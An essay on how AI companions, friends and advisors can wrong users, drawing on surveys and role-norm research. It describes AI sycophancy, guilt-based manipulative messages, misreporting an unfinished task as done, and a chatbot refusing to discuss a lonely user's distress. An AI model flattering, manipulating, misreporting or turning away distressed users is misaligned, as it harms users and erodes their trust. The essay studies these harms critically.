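# Social harms from conversational AI agents that act as companions, advisors and friends

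## Conversational agents that act as companions, advisors and friends

A dialogue agent is an AI system that converses with people in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are dialogue agents, and so are the characters on companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which companies sell for sustained social or emotional conversation. Most people use dialogue agents for information or help with work. A minority talk to them about quarrels with a partner, career decisions or emotional distress, and some return to the same agent for months and think of it as a friend. An agent used in these ways fills a social role, which is a recognised place in a relationship, such as friend or advisor, that carries expectations about how its holder behaves.

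Because of those expectations, an agent can hurt people even when it says nothing toxic or false. A remark that would be harmless from a stranger can hurt when it comes from a friend who has been told why the subject is painful and seems to have forgotten. Several researchers writing in 2023 and 2024 expected such harms to grow as dialogue agents became better at maintaining relationships.

People confided in conversational programs long before the programs could converse well. Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA at MIT between 1964 and 1966. It followed scripted patterns, yet many students found it easy to talk to and told it quite personal things, according to *All too human?* by the Cambridge researcher Henry Shevlin. The scripts made ELIZA's limits easy to spot. Today's dialogue agents run on large language models, which are systems that predict text. Their limits are much less visible because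 they can sustain long, open-ended conversations that adapt to what the user has said before. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a study of chat histories that users of Replika and Character.AI donated.

### What lets an agent hold a role

In *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar describes how developers turn a language model into a dialogue agent. They first train a large neural network to predict missing pieces of text. This network continues a passage well but has no consistent way of answering questions, so developers fine-tune it on many examples of helpful replies. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model produces two replies to the same prompt and a human evaluator picks the better one. An algorithm uses many such choices to train a second model to predict how a rater would judge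 any reply. Finally, developers adjust the first model so that its replies get higher predicted ratings.

The training signal is therefore approval, usually of one reply at a time. The qualities a rater likes in a single reply may not serve someone who comes back every evening for a year. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) warns against agents that aim only to satisfy short-term preferences. That aim can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. Developers can also treat continued use as a sign of approval. Lazar noted with some gloom that research on optimising chatbots for engagement had already appeared in 2023.

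Training gives an agent its general manner. A particular character, or persona, usually comes from instructions that the provider (the company that builds or runs the agent) places before the conversation. Users do not normally see these instructions. Shevlin distinguishes three kinds of persona: those that users can shape themselves, as on Replika; fixed ones that a service offers, including characters from fiction; and those that imitate real people, living or dead.

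Memory takes more engineering, because a language model by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next. It works only from its context window, the text it can take in at once. Providers work around this by storing material outside the model and inserting the relevant parts into the prompt before the model replies. The agent can then ask how the user's interview on Tuesday went. According to Gabriel and colleagues, these interactions are immersive partly because they last for months or even years, allowing experiences to accumulate and support a sense of mutual understanding.

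Acting as a friend or coach also involves starting conversations. A model produces text only when a program calls it, so the provider has to add a trigger, such as a time of day or a missed goal, that prompts a message without the user writing first. This is a small technical step, but its social effect may be larger. *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery, 2024) lists starting a conversation among the features that make a system seem to act with intention, which people already tend to see in machines.

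### Three routes into a role

The most obvious case is a product that a company sells as a companion. Replika, which offered an AI companion "who cares", had more than 10 million registered users when Shevlin was writing in late 2023. He calls such products Social AI, meaning conversational systems whose primary purpose is to meet social needs such as companionship and romance. Hobbyists also build companions, often on openly available models. These companions attract less scrutiny and have fewer safeguards.

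General-purpose assistants can also become companions without being marketed as such. ChatGPT fell outside Shevlin's definition because OpenAI had neither developed nor marketed it as a friend, but people were already using it for entertainment and even romance. Nguyen and colleagues also describe users who deliberately steer general-purpose assistants into relationships.

A company may also give an agent a specific role, such as coach, tutor or therapist. The role is official and fairly narrow, though users may come to depend on the agent for companionship as well. Shevlin groups these systems with general assistants under "indirect" social use, and he warns that such uses may escape rules written for companion products. There is good reason to separate the two, however, because a company that offers a coach has announced a role with known standards, while the maker of a general assistant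 may learn only from users' messages that its product has become a confidant.

In practice, the boundary is unclear. Newsday describes Scott Criqui, a human resources executive in the Kansas City area, who uploaded a statement of his values and his personality assessment results to an AI system so that he could use it as a "personal coach" for checking big decisions. He wondered whether he was unintentionally isolating himself, and said he had to remind himself to talk to other people.

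### How many people use agents this way

Nguyen and colleagues report that 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% use them for emotional support or advice. Both figures come from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. The main report, *Americans and AI 2026* by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), gives the results as one in ten for emotional support and a smaller share for companionship. The exact percentages are in an accompanying chart, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which lists searching for information as the most common use, at 42%.

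These are shares of all adults, and only about half of American adults use chatbots. Among those who do, roughly one in five has turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice and about one in twelve for companionship. Younger adults are much more likely to use chatbots in these ways. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), Pew's breakdown by age, reports that 20% of people aged 18 to 29 use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those aged 65 and over. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 and found that 12% had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot and 16% had used one for casual conversation.

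Elon University's newer survey, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), puts the share much higher, classifying 27% of internet-using US adults as "AI companion users". This broad category includes people who use AI for companionship when lonely, advice on personal matters, romantic chat or entertainment. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, had the polling firm YouGov interview 4,268 internet users between 18 and 22 May, and drew from them a sample of 1,000 companion users, with a margin of error of 3.68 percentage points. Because the category and the population both differ from Pew's, the gap between 10% and 27% does not show that use grew between February and May.

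In Elon University's survey of 1,000 people who talk to AI agents, 31% consider their chatbot a friend, equivalent to about 8% of internet-using adults. Another 15% call the relationship "more complicated" than that. AI is a source of advice on difficult situations with other people for 53% of them. When asked whom they would rather talk with, 59% chose friends or family and 11% chose the AI. If they could no longer discuss personal matters with AI, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all.

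AI companies have better records of users' behaviour than any pollster, but they choose what to release. According to OpenAI figures reported by Newsday, casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection together made up 9% of ChatGPT messages in June 2026, more than double their share in August 2024. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, examined a million conversations and found that about 6% of its users sought personal guidance, mostly on health and careers. About 12% of that group asked about relationships.

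The chat histories that Nguyen and colleagues analysed give some indication of how long these relationships last, which none of the numbers above measures. Among the 63 users of dedicated companion apps whose records had usable dates, the average history spanned 92 days, but the median was a tenth of a day. At least half of these users therefore left a record of a few hours at most, while a few continued for a very long time. The sample is small and consists of volunteers, but it suggests that only a minority of users form lasting relationships with these agents, even on apps designed for them, and that the average duration is far from what almost all users experience.

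### What the early writers predicted

Writers in 2023 and 2024 differed in how much they speculated about the future. Lazar thought that models of GPT-4's level, given a scripted personality, long-term memory and the ability to act, could already simulate friendship more convincingly than anything before them. He worried about what would happen once everybody had such a companion. If a company hosted companions by subscription, users would have to keep paying or lose something they loved much like a pet. A new owner could also instruct every companion on the service to nudge its user's political views. He left open whether companions might also improve mental health and strengthen people's other relationships.

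In his paper, Shevlin expected AI companions to cause problems with well-being, dependence, manipulation and privacy, and he could already point to cases of some of these. Jaswant Singh Chail, who was imprisoned in 2023 over a plot to kill Queen Elizabeth II, had discussed his plans with a Replika girlfriend. The judge remarked that a man so lonely and depressed would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement it appeared to have given him. Shevlin had no such evidence on whether companions erode social skills, and he wrote that little was known about what happens to regular users over time.

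Alberts and colleagues considered dialogue agents in 2024 "not yet" full social actors because they did not start conversations at moments of their own choosing to push an agenda, such as keeping a user to a goal. Developers were working towards agents that would. Safety researchers at the time mostly tested whether an output was helpful, honest and harmless. Alberts and colleagues predicted that these tests would miss much of what could go wrong once agents interrupted, reminded and advised people in daily life.

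Researchers anticipated these harms only in a fairly limited sense. They reasoned from how people respond to machines, what providers stand to gain, and which abilities were then under development. They described how the harms could arise but did not estimate how common they would be. Such a forecast can be wrong if the abilities are never developed, or if they are and people cope with them well enough.

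Conversational agents can now remember earlier conversations. Shevlin judged ChatGPT poorly suited to a lasting relationship because its context window held too little of a long dialogue, but Nguyen and colleagues describe the systems of 2026 as using conversation histories and external memory for continuity. Agents that can act came into commercial use first in business rather than as companions. Gabriel and colleagues noted in 2025 that Salesforce and Nvidia already offered businesses agents for customer service, but they placed in the near future an assistant that could find a cheaper phone contract and make the switch. They described a companion that buys its user a birthday present, or attends a graduation through smart glasses, only as a possibility. It is harder to establish how often agents now start conversations. The "not yet" of Alberts and colleagues describes 2024, and Pew's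 figures cover what people go to a chatbot for, which leaves out any conversation that the agent started.

### Harm and wrong

Alberts and colleagues use "harm" to mean any adverse effect on a person, whether physical, psychological, material or on overall well-being. A wrong is a breach of what one party owes another. The two often occur together, as when an advisor lies to a client who then loses money, but either can occur alone.

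Replika's decision in early 2023 to suspend erotic role-play illustrates the difference between harming users and wronging them. Many users were distraught, and one said it was as if the company had lobotomised his companion. Their distress was a harm, but whether the company also wronged them depends on what it had led them to expect and how it made the change. A provider that withdrew a dangerous feature for good reasons and with fair warning might cause just as much grief without wronging anyone. Conversely, if a companion passes a user's secret to an advertiser who makes no use of it, and the user never finds out, the user has been wronged but not harmed.

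The distinction between harms and wrongs affects what counts as evidence. Researchers can look for harm with loneliness scales, interviews and controlled trials, but identifying a wrong requires an argument about what someone in a given role owes the other person. Feelings are an imperfect guide to wrongs. A user may take offence at a reply that broke no duty, or enjoy the flattery that leads to a bad purchase. Alberts and colleagues nevertheless hold that how a person feels treated matters morally in itself, whether or not the system can intend offence. Their view leaves open who commits the wrong, since software may not be able to have duties to anyone, while the company that runs it plainly can.

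## What a social role requires of whoever fills it

A friend who refuses to hear about someone's bad week lets that person down, but a bank clerk has no duty to sympathize. Whether an agent has treated a user badly therefore depends on which role it was filling and what that role requires.

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) explain such expectations through the idea of appropriateness, a shared sense of what to say and do on a given occasion. It varies with the situation, people's roles and their culture. A man may joke about his own father's failings, but a friend who agrees too heartily has overstepped. People learn these limits from each other's approval and disapproval. Norms among strangers change only when many people change them together, but friends and relatives can make their own. Two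 friends may fall into trading insults as jokes, or a manager and an employee may come to understand that leaving early on Fridays to fetch a child is fine. An agent that remembers past conversations can develop similar understandings with a user, who may then come to expect things of it that no general rule covers.

*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) describes conversation as a cooperative activity whose standards depend on its purpose. At the time, most efforts to improve conversational agents aimed at removing particular harms, such as stereotypes or hateful speech. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argued that removing faults one by one does not tell developers what good conversation is. Part of their account is that different kinds of utterance call for different tests. A statement about the weather is good if it is true. Advice has to suit the listener's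 needs and serve an end the listener has reason to pursue, so an agent could advise someone badly even if all its facts were right.

### Four functions of a relationship

Neither of these accounts describes in detail what a particular role requires. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It examines how far the Relational Norms model, which describes how people judge conduct in human relationships, applies to AI. The model builds on work from the 1970s onwards by the psychologist Margaret Clark, a co-author of the paper, who distinguished relationships in which people help according to need from those in which they keep track of what each gives and receives.

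According to the model, relationships between two people can serve four cooperative functions. Care means helping someone in need without expecting a particular benefit in return. Transaction means exchanging benefits on the understanding that each side gets a fair return. Hierarchy coordinates people who have unequal authority, as when a director tells an actor how to play a scene. Mating covers finding and keeping sexual or romantic partners. Each function addresses a recurring problem of living together. For example, care protects people who cannot give anything in return for the help they need, and transaction guards against exploitation.

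People expect each type of relationship to serve some of these functions and object if it serves others. Which functions these are, and how strongly people hold the expectations, depends on the relationship. Parents owe young children a great deal of care and have authority over them, and almost all societies forbid mating between parents and children. Romantic partners owe each other a great deal of care, and in egalitarian societies neither has authority over the other. Close friends also owe each other care, though usually less of it or in fewer areas of life, and they tend not to mate or keep track of what they owe each other.

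These profiles explain why people judge the same act differently in different relationships. A sexual remark that draws on intimate knowledge may be welcome from a partner but is objectionable from a boss. Most people would condemn a parent who left a child hungry far more harshly than a restaurant owner who turned away someone who could not pay.

The model has some empirical support. In earlier studies, Earp and several of his co-authors measured what Americans expect of various relationships and used the results to predict how other participants would judge behaviour in those relationships. These predictions were more accurate than predictions based on genetic relatedness, social closeness or how much the two people depended on each other.

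The studies provide good evidence that people hold such expectations, but they cannot show that people are right to hold them. Earp and colleagues say explicitly that their model is descriptive and not an ethical theory. It also describes relationships from the outside, by the benefits they produce, while the people in them think about what they owe each other. An expectation needs a further reason to become an obligation. For commercial agents there is often an obvious one, since a company that offers an agent as a friend or coach invites people to rely on it as one.

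### One reply in four roles

Earp and colleagues illustrate the importance of roles with an exchange. A user writes that they feel incredibly lonely and depressed, do not know what to do and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot apologises, says the topic will have to change because it cannot discuss the user's personal life, and recommends looking into other resources.

Earp and colleagues think that if the chatbot were screening people for mental health problems in a wellness app, the reply would seem out of line, perhaps the result of a programming error, and the user might well complain to customer support. The reply would violate the norm of care, in the limited form that a professional owes. A screener does not have to befriend anyone, but its job is to detect this kind of distress, and the reply would turn the user away just as they disclose it.

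Earp and colleagues consider the reply easier to accept if the chatbot is a maths tutor. It could be a deliberate guardrail that keeps the lesson on its subject, and the user might even feel embarrassed about having overshared. A tutor has some authority over the lesson and often works for a fee, but the care a tutor owes mostly concerns the student's learning. This limit helps justify the chatbot's reply.

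Even for a tutor, though, the reply is barely adequate. The user has said that they have nobody to talk to, and "other resources" does not name any person or service. Judged by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's test for advice, the suggestion does little to meet the listener's needs. A decent human tutor would acknowledge what the student had said and tell them who to contact before going back to the maths, if they went back to it at all. Some of this duty comes from the respect that anyone owes a person in distress. The tutor's role adds to the duty if the student is a young child, because care is then central to tutoring.

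Earp and colleagues do not apply the example to friends or companions, but their model easily extends to them. From a friend, the reply would seriously violate the care norm. Friends respond to each other's needs without a contract specifying which needs count, and somebody who will not discuss your personal life is hardly a friend. A friend might also suggest seeing a doctor, but would keep listening.

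Refusing to discuss a user's loneliness is at least as bad when the reply comes from a companion app. Such an app claims to meet that need, so the refusal breaks both the care norm and the agreement under which the user pays the provider for company. The provider may have good reasons not to want a companion to treat depression, but it could still have the agent stay in the conversation, be open about what it cannot do, and help the user reach someone qualified.

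### What friends, companions and advisors owe

Most agents that people confide in act as a friend, companion or advisor, and often as a mixture of these. The roles overlap, but their main requirements differ.

A friend owes the other person goodwill, which means wanting their life to go well for their own sake. A friend also owes them candour, which is a willingness to say unwelcome things, such as that a business plan will probably fail. Friends need both because frank criticism can be cruel when the critic doesn't care about the person, and a friend who cares but avoids unwelcome truths easily slips into flattery.

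A companion has to be present and caring. Being present involves paying attention and being reliable, which includes not disappearing without warning. Someone paid to keep an elderly man company can be a good companion without having a view on how he should invest his savings, and without becoming his friend.

An advisor owes competence and undivided loyalty. Competence includes knowing the limits of one's knowledge. Undivided loyalty means the advice serves the client's ends and nobody else's. A financial advisor who earns a secret commission may still recommend the best product, but the client can no longer rely on the recommendation as a judgement about what is best for them. Warmth is pleasant in an advisor, but the role does not require it.

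The four functions explain only some of these obligations. Goodwill, presence and care fall under the care function. Earp and colleagues discuss competence mainly under hierarchy, where leaders earn trust through sound judgement. Candour and undivided loyalty are harder to derive from the model. These two obligations arise because people act on what friends and advisors tell them, often without being able to check it. They would therefore apply to an agent's advice as much as to a person's.

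### When one agent holds two roles

A single agent often has to satisfy more than one of these standards, and some conflicts between them are manageable. When a user asks late at night whether a former partner will come back, a candid agent may need to give an answer that a caring companion would put off. Human friends routinely handle this through tact and timing, and an agent could do something similar.

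Being both a friend and a seller is much harder. A friend responds to need, whatever the other person can give in return, whereas a seller provides things on condition of payment. If an agent listens to a user's worries about ageing and then recommends a skin cream that its provider profits from, the user is likely to hear the recommendation as friendly advice. The user is less guarded because of the friendship, which helps the provider sell the cream. Earp and colleagues raise a related worry that users of advertising-funded chatbots may believe the chatbot cares about them while it gives commercially slanted advice. They suggest requiring providers to disclose such conflicts of interest. Disclosure would help users discount the advice, but the agent's loyalty would still be divided.

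People who are paid to look after someone can also care about them, as many nurses and nannies do. Earp and colleagues point out that a nanny's employers normally care about the child too, and would try to prepare the child for the nanny leaving. The company behind an AI companion has no comparable concern for the user built into the arrangement.

Designers face a dilemma over how often to remind users that the relationship is commercial. Frequent reminders may disappoint or unsettle users, but playing down the commercial side may lead them to reveal more than they otherwise would. The dilemma is less severe when users pay a subscription fee they know about, which resembles a nurse's salary, and more severe when the provider has a hidden stake in what users buy, disclose or do next.

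Care can also conflict with authority. A good teacher sometimes overrules students for their long-term benefit, and Earp and colleagues ask whether an AI caregiver should be able to lock a door to keep an elderly patient from getting hurt. They suggest that users who are competent to decide could choose in advance to let an agent overrule them, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast. This would respect the user's earlier decision, but somebody would still have to judge when the conditions for overruling them had been met. It also wouldn't help patients who can no longer make such a choice.

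Confusion about roles can be a problem even when the roles' demands are compatible. Leibo and colleagues imagine a phone with two apps that run on the same language model, one labelled "Tech Support" and the other "Comedy Writing Assistant". A user who opens the comedy app accepts its norms and has little ground to complain about jokes. General-purpose assistants usually have no label to show which norms apply, since people can ask about a tax form and a failing marriage in the same text box. Earp and colleagues propose giving an agent one clear primary role with limited secondary functions. A tutor could then offer a child some encouragement but would not become the child's friend.

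### What changes when an AI holds the role

Human roles developed among people who get tired, have needs of their own and can pay attention to only a few others at a time. Dialogue agents do not tire, and one system can talk to a vast number of users at once. They probably also have no experiences, though researchers still debate this. Earp and colleagues assume that current and near-future systems are not sentient and so have no welfare. Asking whom each norm protects, and how, helps to work out which norms still apply.

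Norms that protect whoever fills a role do not apply to an agent that has no welfare. A user does not have to worry about waking the agent at three in the morning, take turns listening, or return its favours. If agents turned out to have experiences, some of these obligations would apply after all.

People may still follow a norm that no longer applies. An agent can be designed to report that it feels sad, and users may then spend time comforting it. It can also appear to do favours that call for something in return. Earp and colleagues note that users who feel a need to reciprocate may give time, money or personal data, which benefits the provider. These risks make a good case for a new norm against agents claiming needs they do not have.

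Norms that protect the user still apply when an agent fills the role, because the user's side of the relationship is much the same as it would be with a person. People who confide in an agent still need it to respond to what they have said, keep their secrets and tell them the truth. Bad advice can hurt them whoever gives it. If anything, an agent has fewer excuses than a friend for neglecting these duties, because it is never too exhausted to listen.

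The difficult cases are norms that protect users only because humans have limitations. For example, when a friend ends a late-night conversation because they need to sleep, the other person also gets to bed. A tireless agent removes this protection, so a provider that cares about the user's interests would have to replace it with a deliberate limit or a suggestion to stop. Constant availability may also affect what people expect from each other. Earp and colleagues cite early evidence, published in 2020, that people who get immediate help from AI agents begin to expect it from human agents.

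A friend who gives up an evening to listen shows that the other person matters to them, because they could have spent it on something else. An agent gives up nothing comparable, so its attention does not show that the user matters to it, even though it may be useful and more patient than any friend's. No rule can change this, but providers can at least avoid suggesting that the agent has singled a user out for affection.

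Having many users also complicates loyalty. Two spouses might separately ask the same agent about their quarrel, each believing that it is on their side. A human counsellor would have to tell them that they were both clients, or withdraw. Whether an agent must do the same depends largely on whether information can pass between the two accounts and whether the agent helps one spouse get the better of the other. Ordinary norms of loyalty do not settle such cases, because no human advisor has millions of clients who are sometimes each other's opponents.

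Authority may also need rethinking. Earp and colleagues observe that AI agents may be unable to have authority if it requires being able to take moral responsibility. Users might still defer to an agent that is usually right. Human advisors are trustworthy partly because they can be held accountable for mistakes. When an agent gives the advice, a person or company has to take on that accountability.

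### Crediting an agent with a role it cannot fill

Users can overestimate how much of a role an agent can fill. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini call this error social misattribution in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* (2025). Someone makes it when they misread a conversation and so credit the other party with a role, or a quality belonging to that role, that requires abilities the other party lacks.

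People make the same mistake about each other. Ferrario and colleagues describe a respected entomology teacher who takes on a course in the history of music. He plays the clarinet and has read a few books over the summer, but he does not know the subject. His students treat him as an expert because of his confident manner, his vague but credible answers and his reputation from teaching entomology. The mistake develops as they interact, because their treating him as an authority helps him keep up the part.

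With agents, the error can start with one correct answer, which may lead a user to think that the system understands the difference between ants and termites. After a few more answers, they may think that it understands the difference as an entomologist would, and begin to trust its advice about the hornets' nest on the porch. Ferrario and colleagues see this as a social form of anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human traits to nonhuman things.

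They trace the gap to the difference between an object's technical function, which is what its designers built it to do, and its social functions, which are the uses people find for it. A chair's technical function is to support someone sitting down, but people can also use it to block a door. A language model's technical function is to predict the next piece of text, and people use it to play roles. Misattribution arises when a role needs more than the technical function can support.

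Some researchers have recommended thinking of agents as playing characters to avoid anthropomorphism. Ferrario and colleagues disagree, because they think engaging with the character draws people in. Their main example is an agent marketed as an "empathetic" psychiatrist. After several helpful conversations, a user may believe that the agent understands their emotional needs and defer to its recommendations. Ferrario and colleagues argue that the agent lacks the feelings and understanding that the user trusts it to have.

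The concept is useful, but their standard for what an agent cannot do is partly philosophical. They hold that real expertise requires virtues such as conscientiousness and intellectual curiosity, so an agent could give consistently accurate advice and still not count as an expert. Many users care more about accuracy than about these virtues. A system's advice on hornets has to be tested to find out how good it is, because its quality can't be inferred from the fact that the system works by predicting text.

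It is better to assess each requirement of a role separately, because people can be right about one and badly wrong about another. They may, for example, trust a competent agent to be impartial about its provider's products. An advisor's competence can be measured, but its loyalty depends largely on how its provider earns money and what the provider instructs it to do. Current agents probably cannot feel a friend's goodwill, though they may reliably behave as a person with goodwill would.

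People who talk to an agent as a friend are not always mistaken about what it is. Earp and colleagues distinguish believing that an agent has feelings from acting as though it does, as people do when absorbed in fiction. A lonely user may get real comfort from a character they know to be artificial. Earp and colleagues also report that people sometimes perceive AI systems as more empathetic than human caregivers. Misattribution becomes dangerous when the user relies on a quality the agent lacks, for example by following a companion's advice about medication because it seems to care.

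Ferrario and colleagues recommend that organisations publish which roles their agents can appropriately play and give examples of roles they cannot. They also favour adding friction to conversations so that users stop and think about what they are talking to. They present both ideas as preliminary and have not tested whether either reduces misattribution.

### Do roles vary too much between cultures?

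Friendship and other roles carry different expectations in different places, which makes it harder to judge agents by the norms of their roles. Earp and colleagues give the example of neighbours, who may look after one another without keeping track of favours in a rural Chinese farming community but owe each other very little in a big-city apartment block. Roles also change over time. Doctors in many places used to make decisions for their patients and now more often make decisions with them. The studies that tested the model's predictions used American participants. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that their analysis concerns ideal speech in English and may not apply to other languages or traditions.

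Cultures may disagree about whether an AI agent can hold a social role. Earp and colleagues suggest that a Confucian view, in which relationships require felt emotion and authentic human connection, could support caution about AI companions. In Japan, by contrast, some people have held funerals for robotic companions.

Earp and colleagues reply by distinguishing "thin" functions from "thick" norms. They hypothesise that every society needs some way of organising care, exchange, authority and mating, while what counts as caring or respectful varies from place to place. This is plausible, but it does not fully answer the objection. Leibo and colleagues draw on the philosopher Michael Walzer to argue that people do not experience their morality as a universal core with local additions. They can feel a breach of a purely local norm as strongly as a breach of a universal one. An agent that fulfils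 the thin function of friendship could therefore still offend a user by breaking a local norm.

Leibo and colleagues would prefer a variety of agents that communities can adapt to their own norms, and they conclude that developers should not look for one standard of appropriateness. An agent built to suit everyone would behave like a corporate customer service representative, which is roughly how they describe many existing systems.

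Local norms cannot fully determine how an agent should behave either, because some limits on how anyone may treat a person have to come from outside the role. Leibo and colleagues recognise that conduct considered appropriate may be unjust. People once considered slavery appropriate, and in present-day workplaces unrewarding tasks fall disproportionately on women, who are asked to do them more often and agree more often. An agent that learned the role of assistant or girlfriend from prevailing expectations could also learn the injustices in them.

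The objection is strong against a worldwide code of conduct for AI friends, but weaker against the claim that agents should meet the standards of their roles, because those standards can account for who the user is and what the provider has promised. Standards of candour probably vary most, since bluntness that one person takes as a sign of friendship may humiliate another. An advisor's duties vary less. Where families make decisions together, good advice may have to consider the parents' wishes as well as the client's, but people everywhere have reason to object if a third party has secretly paid for the advice.

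An agent often won't know which norms a user has in mind. Leibo and colleagues borrow a story from the philosopher Peter Railton about Martha, a traveller who is stranded overnight in Dallas and happily calls an old college friend. If she were stranded in Tokyo, where another old friend lives, she would hesitate because she wouldn't know whether a call would be welcome or would impose a duty of hospitality. Martha can't easily find out without making the call, but an agent can ask users early on whether they want comfort or a frank opinion, and ask again when the conversation changes.

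## The ways an agent can treat a person badly

An agent commits a failure of social conduct when it treats a person in a way that breaks the norms of its role, the situation or their shared history. A coaching agent can usually congratulate a user on losing weight without doing anything wrong. But if she told it last week that she is losing weight because she is ill, an agent that congratulates her is ignoring something it had good reason to take into account.

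Content harm is visible in an output taken by itself, such as a slur or a false claim about a medicine. An agent can also fail in its role toward a person in a way that nobody could find by reading the message alone. Both harms occur when an agent calls a client names during a coaching session, because the text is offensive and the agent has failed as a coach.

A technical malfunction is a fault in how a system works, such as a lost message. The term describes the cause of an event, while "failure of social conduct" describes how someone is treated, so one event can be both. Suppose a companion app's memory fails and the companion asks a widow how her husband is. Engineers will look for a bug, but the widow has still had a painful exchange with something she confides in.

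Awkwardness is harder to separate from bad treatment. A stilted phrase or a joke repeated for the third time sounds unnatural, but it rarely gives users reason to complain about how the agent treated them. Awkwardness becomes bad treatment when it implies something about the person, such as that their news does not matter, or when it continues after they have objected.

### A classification of harms in conversation

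Alberts and colleagues classify these harms by how they occur. An agent can harm someone directly in the conversation or by influencing what the person later thinks or does. Harm can also build up over a relationship from exchanges that would each be bearable alone. A single exchange may belong to more than one class.

| How the harm reaches the person | Form | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | Overt | Slurs, name-calling, tactless remarks about someone's flaws |
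| Directly | Covert | Changing the subject, seeming sarcasm, unneeded help, patronising praise |
| Through influence | Misleading | Describing a toxic plant as edible, or reporting an unfinished task as done |
| Through influence | Manipulating | Pressing a user with "Why are you ignoring me?" |
| Through accumulation | Repeated or inconsistent treatment | Making the same mistake again and again, or showing that earlier expressions were untrue |

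Filters for toxic language and tests of accuracy can already catch many overt and misleading cases, because a slur or a false claim about a plant is visible in the text. The classification is more useful for the other forms. But the same false claim may do more damage once a user has learned to trust the agent, because, as Alberts and colleagues point out, people are more likely to believe an agent that is right 99% of the time.

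### How a friendly remark can hurt

Covert harm is possible because people infer meaning beyond the literal words they hear. Philosophers of language distinguish a sentence, which means much the same to every speaker of the language, from an utterance, which is someone's use of words on a particular occasion. Listeners work out much of an utterance's meaning from what they and the speaker both know.

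Alberts and colleagues give the example of a fitness message: "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" Praise normally implies an achievement, and taking no steps isn't one, so the user looks for another explanation, most obviously sarcasm. The message may come from a template that inserts each day's count into a stock sentence, but a user who knows this can still feel mocked. The same message might be appropriate for someone whose surgeon has ordered a day in bed.

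An agent can treat a person badly in covert ways, through what its behavior implies. In passive aggression, a remark seems sarcastic or insincere. Changing the subject when a user raises something painful is dismissive because it implies that what the user said did not deserve an answer. Condescension often takes the form of unnecessary help, which suggests a low opinion of the person's ability because people mostly offer help to those who seem to need it.

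Infantilising an adult means giving them the pity, praise or tone of voice that suits a child. Alberts and colleagues draw on the philosopher Adam Cureton, who describes how people infantilise disabled adults by impatiently finishing their sentences, heaping praise on their mediocre achievements, or talking to their caregivers instead of to them. A dialogue agent can easily overpraise too, especially if its training rewarded encouraging replies. Users who have faced such treatment all their lives, as many women and older adults have, may notice it sooner and have more reason to mind.

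### What smartphone users complained about

Some of the evidence behind the classification comes from much simpler systems. For *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (2024), Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek asked 80 adult smartphone users in August 2022 to describe times when they disliked how an automated system spoke to them. The respondents lived in mainly English-speaking countries, just over half of them in the UK. They gave 84 examples of phone notifications and 62 from other systems, such as self-checkout machines.

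Eleven of the respondents then took part in a week of experience sampling, in which people record events as they happen. They switched on their app notifications, except for personal messages and email, and noted each one whose phrasing bothered them. Ten of them made 125 entries in total, and one had nothing to report. The researchers also interviewed all 11 and invited them to online workshops, where small groups discussed how systems such as a therapy chatbot or a robot carer for elderly people should treat their users.

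The researchers found four manipulative tactics in these accounts:

- **Playing on emotions** (21% of survey respondents). Apps claimed to miss users or be sorry to see them go. One respondent felt sad about ignoring an app, while wanting to be able to ignore it.
- **Being pushy** (26%). Systems gave orders, nagged or used capitals and exclamation marks to create urgency.
- **Mothering** (8%). A bedtime reminder made one respondent feel bad about not being ready for bed.
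- **Being passive-aggressive** (6%). The language app Duolingo sent a message in which one cartoon character complained that the user was ignoring another.

More people described situational failures, in which a message offended because it did not fit the circumstances. Half of the respondents gave examples of tactless or insensitive messages. One participant, proud of having just climbed a mountain for the first time, was notified that they had achieved 73% of their step goal. Another, who used to drink more than they liked, got a mid-afternoon suggestion to order alcohol. A malfunction can also become mistreatment, as when a self-checkout machine wrongly detected an item and kept repeating its instruction to remove it, which left a shopper feeling accused of stealing.

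The second situational failure, which 35% described, was a tone that did not suit the relationship. An investing app told an adult user "well done" and "good job", and several people objected to friendly language from companies that had not earned it. The third, which 39% described, was obviously faking an ability, for example by expressing concern for the user in a message clearly sent to everyone. Some felt this insulted their intelligence.

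### Dark patterns and anti-patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they might otherwise have avoided, as some cookie banners do. A social dark pattern does this with social cues, such as guilt or affection, and serves someone else's ends. A social anti-pattern offends or hurts people because it doesn't suit the situation, even though it isn't meant to steer them. For example, a designer might have a system call people "sweetie", expecting them to enjoy it, but users might find it sexist.

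The distinction matters mainly because it affects how a company responds to complaints. A company usually has good reason to fix an anti-pattern, since it annoys customers and gains the company nothing, but a dark pattern may be working as the company intended, and removing it could cost money.

A clumsy attempt to help can be difficult to tell from an attempt to exploit when seen from outside. A phone's bedtime reminder used the same worried, parental tone as a game's notification that asked whether the user was stressed and suggested a break to play. Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek define dark patterns regardless of intention, so they do not have to guess at motives. Under their definition, a design is a dark pattern if it manipulates people by inducing emotions or false beliefs, through means or towards goals that they did not know about or agree to. A well-meant health reminder that works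 through shame could therefore qualify. This makes the concept easier to apply, but it also puts clumsy help in the same category as exploitation.

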